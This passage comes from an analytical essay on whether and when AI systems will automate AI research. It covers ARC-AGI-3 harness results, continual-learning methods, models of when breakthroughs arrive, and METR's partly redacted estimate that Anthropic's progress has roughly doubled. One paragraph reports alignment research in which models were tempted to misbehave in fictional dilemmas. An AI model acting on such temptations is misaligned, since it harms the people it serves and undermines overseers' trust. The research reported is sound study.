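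The unevenness extends to questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

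Random errors alone would cause some of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones would be, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore good for finding weak spots but poor for estimating how often they would matter in ordinary work.

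Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This is encouraging for automating AI research, which consists mostly of text, code and numbers. An agent that misreads a graph can usually ask for the underlying data. The inconsistency is more worrying, because someone has to find the rare bad answer before an expensive experiment depends on it.

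### Learning unfamiliar rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is the closest thing to a direct test of learning something new. An agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but not the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it takes to complete each level, compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means that it finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The test therefore measures sample efficiency as well as success, though it counts only moves in the game, not the computation used to choose them.

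The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games was only 0.51% in March 2026, when the test came out, and 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that lets the model keep notes as it plays, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, called a provider adapter (EconoTimes, 2026). By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a special set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

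A model's score can depend heavily on its set-up, or harness, the software that controls what the model sees at each step and what it keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with two harness settings on, one that kept the model's previous reasoning and one that condensed older material when space ran short. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

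Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema. The model writes the suspected rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves before making them. Without any change to the models' weights, Schema raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, and a combination of two Claude models reached 99%.

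The models' apparent inability to learn new rules was therefore largely an inability to keep track of evidence and use it methodically. But people supplied the method after seeing what sort of game the test contains. Games with low scores also got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the better result counted. A cautious reading is that current models can work out unfamiliar rules when feedback is quick and someone has given them a good procedure. The same kind of help could be useful in automated AI research, since researchers already write down hypotheses and test them. But a research project, unlike a game, seldom shows within seconds that a move was wrong.

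### From checkable answers to open-ended research

An automatic checker makes a fallible model far more useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, someone has to choose among 300 plausible-looking arguments, and a random choice is right 1% of the time. Similarly, reinforcement learning can reward a rare success during training only if something identifies it.

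Mathematics is becoming easier to check. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify, producing about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. By November the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A system that can translate its own arguments this way can find its mistakes without a person. Parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, though the choice of what to work on cannot.

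A checker also rewards only what it checks. In August Alpöge announced, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a question that had resisted many attempts. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper was poorly written. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind October's 372 results could use them for all sorts of new things. But a person or an AI system has to understand those ideas first, and understanding is harder to grade than a proof. People had also chosen the problems, which takes research taste.

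A great deal therefore depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Huan, Li and colleagues tested this fairly directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than twenty publicly available models tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not gained much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities, while copies trained by reinforcement, based on whether their own answers were right, improved in other subjects as well.

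This gives some support to Amodei's view that reinforcement learning will generalise as it is applied to a broader range of tasks, but it is limited evidence that the gains would extend to research. The model was small by 2026 standards, and the "other subjects" were tests that also had answers to score, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. A better test would train a model only on checkable problems, then have experts judge research plans it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

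Efforts to train models' behaviour are also evidence, because good conduct, too, is hard to score. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models were then tested on fictional dilemmas in which they themselves were tempted to misbehave. Although this is quite different from giving advice, their misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it made no difference in separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

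These two accounts are compatible if models carry the reasoning behind a behaviour over to new situations, and learn that reasoning more readily from explanations than from many graded examples. Research taste might work the same way. If so, training a model on experienced researchers' explanations of why they dropped a project could teach it more than training it on the results of a thousand small experiments. This is a guess, but laboratories could test it with the many such discussions they already have on record.

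### Can models keep learning after release?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are over in an afternoon. Learning a job takes months, and the usual way to make a neural network learn anything lasting is to change its weights, which brings the risk of catastrophic forgetting. The cause is simple. Training on new material moves the weights in whatever direction most reduces the error on that material, and the old material has no influence unless it is there too. Write *L*ₙ for the error on the new task and *L*ₒ for the error on the old one. A small training step of size *η* on the new task changes the old error by about

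−*η* ∇*L*ₒ · ∇*L*ₙ,

where ∇ marks the direction in which each error rises fastest. When the two directions broadly agree, learning the new task helps with the old one. When they conflict, each step makes the model a little worse at what it already knew, and thousands of steps can wipe out a skill.

Mixing old examples in with the new ones works well and is what developers do between releases, but it is slow and expensive to do every time an agent learns something. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind, a group that included Hassabis, proposed another remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Their method estimates how much each weight mattered to the earlier tasks and adds a penalty for moving it:

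*L*ₙ + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)².

Here *θ*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *θ*ᵢ\* is its value after the old tasks, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance, and *λ* is the strength of the protection. With this protection, the network could learn several Atari games one after another. But each new task leaves fewer weights free to change, so a system that protects everything it has learned eventually has trouble learning more.

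Recent work tries to confine each change to a small part of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a small model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any given input. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. After ordinary training on the new facts, the model's score on an older set of general-knowledge questions dropped by 89%. The drop was 71% with a common method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, and 11% with the sparse method. This is a large improvement, but learning a list of facts is much easier than learning how a laboratory works.

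A model can also decide what to study. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to better answers. When the model had to answer questions without seeing the passage again, its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47% after training on its own notes as well. But as it studied more passages, its performance on the earlier ones declined. How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning damaged old skills less than imitation did for the same gain on a new task, apparently because it changes the model's behaviour less.

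Some systems avoid the problem by changing their weights only temporarily. In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights to the few worked examples in one puzzle, solves it, and then discards the adjustment, so nothing it learned carries over to the next puzzle. This has been useful on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and Faisal credits the year's gains partly to adaptation during the test.

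The other routes don't change the weights. A longer context window lets an agent use more of its history, but in the standard design the model compares each piece of text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work. Condensing old material saves space but may drop details that matter later. Notes and files outside the model can grow without limit and are easy for people to inspect and correct. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the most impressive evidence for this approach, since good record-keeping multiplied models' scores without any change to their weights.

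None of these results is the breakthrough that Hassabis and Patel have been waiting for. The memory methods work very well over hours, when the agent can write down everything relevant, and the methods that change the weights can add facts to small models without much damage. Neither kind of method has produced an agent that, after six months, is clearly better at its job than a fresh copy with the same notes and still as good at everything else. But the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months with a better model and ordinary note-taking, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the next step needs a new idea.

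## Can anyone estimate when a conceptual breakthrough will come?

If AI systems cannot take over all of AI research until someone has a new idea, a forecaster must estimate when that idea will arrive, even though nobody has thought of it yet, or at least nobody has recognised it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it. But his argument applies more to the content of a discovery than to its timing. A forecaster may still be able to estimate the timing without knowing the content, as an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

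Forecasters can do better when they have a theory of what to look for. Physicists knew roughly what energies a collider would need to reveal the Higgs boson, so they could plan the search years ahead. AI has no such theory. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers optimise systems directly for the scores that measure progress, so performance can rise quickly without a mature science behind it. Nobody can calculate what a system needs in order to learn on the job as people do, or how far off such a system is.

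That leaves the judgement of people working on the problem and the record of past breakthroughs, which is public but short. Hassabis's and Sutskever's date ranges rest largely on judgement, which outsiders can hardly check.

### Five breakthroughs and their dates

Five advances since 2010 appear on most lists of AI breakthroughs. Deep convolutional networks recognise images by applying the same small filters across a picture. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, lets a model relate each word in a text directly to the others. The third and fourth are large-scale pretraining and learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between its answers. The most recent is reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises solving problems by writing out long chains of working.

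| Advance | Early paper | Landmark result | Wide use (approximate) | Years from paper to wide use | Years since previous landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 24 | – |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | 5 |
| Large-scale pretraining | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 | 2 |

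Most of these ideas were published years before they had much effect. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes, but the method's great success came only after there were large collections of labelled photographs and graphics chips fast enough to train networks on them. *AI Generations* (2025), a history of the field, also argues that the deep learning era could not have begun without decades of earlier work on algorithms. Learning from human feedback started with Atari games and simulated robots in 2017 and reached the public in ChatGPT five years later.

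The gaps between landmarks average three years, but their pattern depends on debatable dates. The table dates large-scale pretraining to 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT appeared, which gives gaps of 5, 1, 4 and 2 years. If only GPT-3, from 2020, counts as "large-scale", the gaps become 5, 3, 2 and 2 years and look like steady acceleration.

The count depends even more on the definition. A strict judge, who excludes anything that scaling and refinement would have supplied anyway, could strike three of the five and leave two. Convolutional networks were an old idea by 2012, large-scale pretraining is partly just scaling, and human feedback mostly made existing abilities easier to use. A generous judge could add residual connections (which made very deep networks trainable), diffusion models for images and several others, and reach ten or more. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's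 November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, with another age of research to follow. Yet two of the five landmarks fall within his age of scaling.

### A model of random arrival

The simplest model treats breakthroughs like calls to a switchboard. They arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and one arrival makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the average is *λ* per year, the chance of exactly *k* arrivals in *t* years is

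e^(−*λt*) (*λt*)^*k* / *k*!

At an average rate of one breakthrough every four years, the expected number in three years is 0.75. The chance of none is e^(−0.75), or 47.2%, so the chance of at least one is 53%. The chance of exactly one is 0.75 × 47.2%, or 35.4%, which leaves 17% for two or more.

| Assumed average rate | At least one within 3 years | At least two within 3 years | Median wait for the first | Median wait for the second |
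|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every six years | 39% | 9% | 4.2 years | 10.1 years |
| One every four years | 53% | 17% | 2.8 years | 6.7 years |
| One every two years | 78% | 44% | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| One a year | 95% | 80% | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |

It therefore matters a great deal whether Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs turn out to be one or two. If breakthroughs come once every four years on average, needing the second adds about four years to the median wait. In this model, time already spent waiting doesn't shorten the wait that remains, so after three years without a breakthrough, the median wait for the next is still 2.8 years.

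The rate is an assumption. If nothing since 2024 belongs on the list of five, then four breakthroughs have come in the roughly fourteen years since the first, or one every three and a half years. But four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if everyone accepted the list and the model, a 90% confidence interval would run from about one every ten years to one every year and a half. Disagreement about what counts as a breakthrough widens the range further.

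### Why the rate may not be steady

More researchers, more computing power and AI labour should all raise the rate of breakthroughs, because they allow more attempts. If the rate doubles from one every four years to one every two, the chance of at least one breakthrough within three years rises from 53% to 78%, and the chance of at least two rises from 17% to 44%.

But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The past rate of AI breakthroughs may look fairly steady only because research effort grew about as fast as the difficulty.

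Genewein and colleagues doubt that this will slow AI research much once AI systems can do it. They estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so after about fifteen months a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost, whereas training more human researchers takes years and is expensive. They concede that extra artificial researchers would speed up only the thinking, since they must still run experiments and wait for the results.

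Extra AI labour might also fail to produce a conceptual breakthrough. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by one of its contributors, Alexander Lerchner, that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw experience. For example, a model trained on an equally large body of text from before Newton would probably never reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If Lerchner is right, AI systems would speed up the testing of ideas but would not supply the most original ones. The mathematical results of 2026 count somewhat against the hypothesis, though many of them combined known tools.

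Forecasters also need to predict a particular breakthrough, while the historical rate covers breakthroughs of any kind. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. All five advances in the table have entered wide use since then, and none of them solved it. If breakthroughs come once every four years but only half are of the kind that automated research needs, a useful one comes once every eight years, and the chance of getting one within three years falls from 53% to 31%.

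Nobody knows how many ideas are needed, either. Take Hassabis's April estimate of even odds that something is missing, and split the "missing" half equally between one idea and two. At one breakthrough every four years, if any breakthrough will do, the chance that no idea is still missing after three years is

0.50 + 0.25 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.17,

or about 68%. Someone who is certain that one or two ideas are missing, and thinks each number equally likely, gets only 35%. Doubling the arrival rate would raise that 35% to 61%, so whether anything is missing at all matters slightly more here than a doubling of the pace of discovery.

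### A few large ideas or many small ones?

If AI advances through many small improvements, their total should be fairly predictable, as a casino's yearly takings are. If it depends on a few large ideas, they will arrive at irregular times and be harder to predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to find out which is the case. It starts from an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* warns that a wide range of values fits the data.

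Gundlach and colleagues first replaced modern components of small transformers with older ones, trained the networks, and measured how much more computation each needed to reach the same error. Most modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Their savings overlapped, so all the tested changes since the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, together reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

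They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. In both designs the error above an irreducible minimum falls as a power of the computation *C*. Write it as *a C*^(−*α*) for the LSTM and *b C*^(−*β*) for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with computation *C*, an LSTM needs more by a factor proportional to

*C*^(*β*/*α* − 1).

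If the two exponents were equal, this factor would be the same at every scale. If *β* is 1.3 times *α*, every tenfold increase in computation doubles the transformer's advantage.

The measurements imply that, at the scale of training in 2023, the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between larger networks and more text, adds a factor of 3.7. Everything else adds a factor of only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which attribute 72% of the total to the transformer and 88% to the two large changes together. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the transformer was worth roughly four years of growth in computing power and, by that measure, comfortably qualifies as a conceptual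 breakthrough.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTMs grew as models got larger, so comparing new models with LSTMs would have shown continual algorithmic progress even if researchers had found nothing new after the transformer.

Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, takes this explanation seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic. He notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM experiments used under 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the budgets to which the results are applied. His best guess is that software improvements of all kinds now cut the computation needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3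 would have brought a millionfold gain, yet the two designs are not very different.

Much of the difference may be in the training data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), drawing on experience rather than detailed measurement. Patel and Han then tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by pairing public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They warn against dismissing the recipes, because many changes in model design helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Their models were also tiny, and small models gain more from carefully chosen text.

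Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), gives a rough example of how small gains multiply. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 after about $73 of training, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. None of these is a conceptual breakthrough, though both models already used the transformer.

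Other studies also find gradual progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go and other fields, in which improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over several years. Grace considered those figures optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems that progress quickly. Genewein and colleagues credit most of AI's efficiency gains to many small changes. Gundlach's group disagrees with them about the history, and larger-scale experiments could settle part of that disagreement.

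All these studies mainly measure efficiency, which is a poor gauge of new abilities. Byrnes argues that human feedback and reasoning training don't really fit on a scale of efficiency, and Gundlach's group left out recent reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict steady efficiency growth and still miss the next new ability.

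### Ideas that work only at scale

A needed idea may already have been published. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by only 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher with a small budget would see little reason to pursue it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better.

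Ho thinks that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. He also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Laboratories therefore cannot identify the next breakthrough just by reading the literature, and testing every candidate in a large run would be far too expensive.

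For an idea of this kind, the date depends on when someone can afford to test it and decides to, which is easier to forecast than when someone will think of a new idea. One of the continual learning methods that researchers have tried on small models may work at scale. If so, the random-arrival model is too pessimistic, because it includes time for a discovery that has already been made. But all of these methods may fail at scale, and the published results can't show whether they will.

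### Recognising a breakthrough after it arrives

Large ideas do show up in measurements of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that the later jump came from the same breakthrough reaching a second company, though a more popular explanation is coding agents. Even a proven idea may therefore take a year to change the pace at a leading competitor.

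A jump in 2026 is harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A major new idea could explain this, as could AI systems helping with research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary human research and the delayed increase in scale arrived together. That explanation fits OpenAI's public statements but hasn't been confirmed.

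Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Pachocki's view deserves some weight because he can see unpublished work, but 2027 is only the early end of a range, and he gives no probability.

### Extending the paradigm or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advance that could both be called breakthroughs. An evolution adds something to the current approach, in which developers pretrain a large transformer, refine it and then freeze its weights. A paradigm shift replaces a basic part of that approach, for example with a completely new architecture or a different way of adjusting the weights. Their speculative examples include chips that imitate neurons and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of by predicting human text.

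Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for human-level AGI, though Amodei, for one, disagrees. But they class the usual missing ingredients, including continual learning, almost unlimited context and sound decisions in interactive settings, as evolutions, because large research communities are already working on them with leading models. Most of what Hassabis has called possible breakthroughs would also count as evolutions. The current paradigm might then develop fairly smoothly into AGI as developers add components, although Genewein and colleagues do not rule out that some flaws, such as models' tendency to make things up, will require deeper changes.

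They consider true paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict, and expect them mostly when the current approach reaches its limits. This conflicts with the random-arrival model, which assumes that breakthroughs come at the same rate whether or not anyone needs them. While scaling and refinement still bring gains, a laboratory has little reason to risk its largest training runs on a new approach. If progress stalled, thousands of researchers would start looking for alternatives, and the rate of breakthroughs might rise just when the historical record looked most discouraging.

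## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

AI companies can measure how much of their current research AI systems do, but until recently they told outsiders little about it. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that public evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from the companies. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI published much more, and Anthropic let an outside group examine its internal records.

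### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The outside group was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

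METR estimated that Anthropic's current pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, is about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team shared this conclusion. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

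The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could first use it.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 |
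| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| AECI, range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3–3 |

At 1.9 times the old pace, models make nearly two years of progress in one. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from changing an assumption about the relative difficulty of the test tasks. An index needs such an assumption to compare a rise from 90% to 95% on an easy test with a rise from 10% to 20% on a hard one. If it assumes larger differences in difficulty between the hard tests, recent models seem to have improved faster. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that its best models get nearly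 everything right, so fewer questions can distinguish new models.

METR said the figure of 1.4 might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

### A steeper trend or a single jump?

Early in 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a more capable line of models than its previous best, Claude Opus. A new line could raise the scores once without making later progress faster. That explanation is much less plausible when unreleased models are included, because their scores kept rising steeply afterwards. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for it.

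A combination of a one-time jump and a steeper trend is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, and found that a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one fitted quite well. On that fit, Anthropic would still be moving faster than before, but a forecaster who projected the full factor of 1.9 forward would be treating the one-time jump as part of the yearly trend.

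nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the delayed effect of reasoning training, points out that the industry's leading edge has not doubled its pace twice. If coding agents caused Anthropic's doubling, it is odd that it was about the same size as OpenAI's in 2024, before agents were much use, and that OpenAI's public scores show no further doubling. The public data are sparse, though, and METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked.

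### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

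If the pace of research has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. Using the estimate of 1.4 times instead of a doubling, the same share gives 1.32 times.

Nearly all of what AI systems do in AI research is still assistance to human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" in those parts, which suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

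Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts as missing. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

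Readers can check the AECI trend, which supports an acceleration of some size, but METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are redacted, so readers have to take the 80% figure on trust. There is some reason to trust METR, which took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, kept control of its methods and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find much acceleration. However, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it future access to companies. Anthropic also offered one team member a job, which the member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

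Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### From acceleration to uplift

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Her argument has three steps.

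The first step goes from overall progress to software. Because effective compute is a product of training compute and algorithmic gains, the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose software normally supplies a share *s* of progress, and training compute keeps growing as before. To speed up overall progress by a factor *a*, software gains must then speed up by

*m* = 1 + (*a* − 1)/*s*.

For a doubling, *m* is 3 if software supplies half of normal progress and 2.5 if it supplies two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that software improves tenfold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training computation, that would make software's share, *s*, about 0.62 and *m* about 2.6. If software supplied 40% of progress, *m* would be 3.5.

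The second step goes from software to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*^*α* *K*^(1−*α*),

where *L* is research labour, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *α* is the weight of labour. She gives the two inputs equal weight, so *α* is one half. Doubling the labour alone then raises the rate by only the square root of 2, about 1.41. To multiply the rate by *m*, labour must grow by *m* squared, which is 4 to 9.

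This step is very sensitive to the weight given to labour. With a weight of two thirds, the necessary labour speed-up falls to between 2.8 and 5.2. With one third, it is between 8 and 27. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing experiments, for example by choosing experiments better. If research were like the baker's bread, which spends half its time rising and baking, no amount of labour could multiply software progress by 2.5. Tom Davidson, who studies how automation might affect the pace of AI research, regards the doubling as evidence against such strict limits, though he adds in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that compute could still become a bottleneck a little later.

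Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory normally offsets this by hiring people and buying chips. After a year at double speed, Anthropic has used up two years' worth of the easier ideas but has done only one year's hiring. If each year's worth of progress required 50% more labour, to take an illustrative figure, AI would have to make up for the missing year of hiring, which would raise the middle of Cotra's range from 6.5 to nearly 10. Cotra's own estimate is "maybe" 10, though substantially more or less is plausible. If ideas are not getting harder to find, the range stays at 4 to 9.

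The table shows how the first two steps depend on METR's figure, assuming that software supplies between half and two thirds of normal progress and that labour and experiment compute have equal weight.

| Acceleration due to AI | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up, before diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (all developers included, 80% due to AI) | 1.5–1.6 | 2.2–2.7 |
| 1.8 (pace doubled, 80% due to AI) | 2.2–2.6 | 4.8–6.8 |
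| 2 (pace doubled, all due to AI) | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 (top of METR's range, all due to AI) | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Cotra's tenfold uplift is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. That is more than a team of ten would usually provide, because ten people working together seldom get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. Her extrapolation towards superintelligence within a year depends on whether the speed-up keeps leading to further speed-ups.

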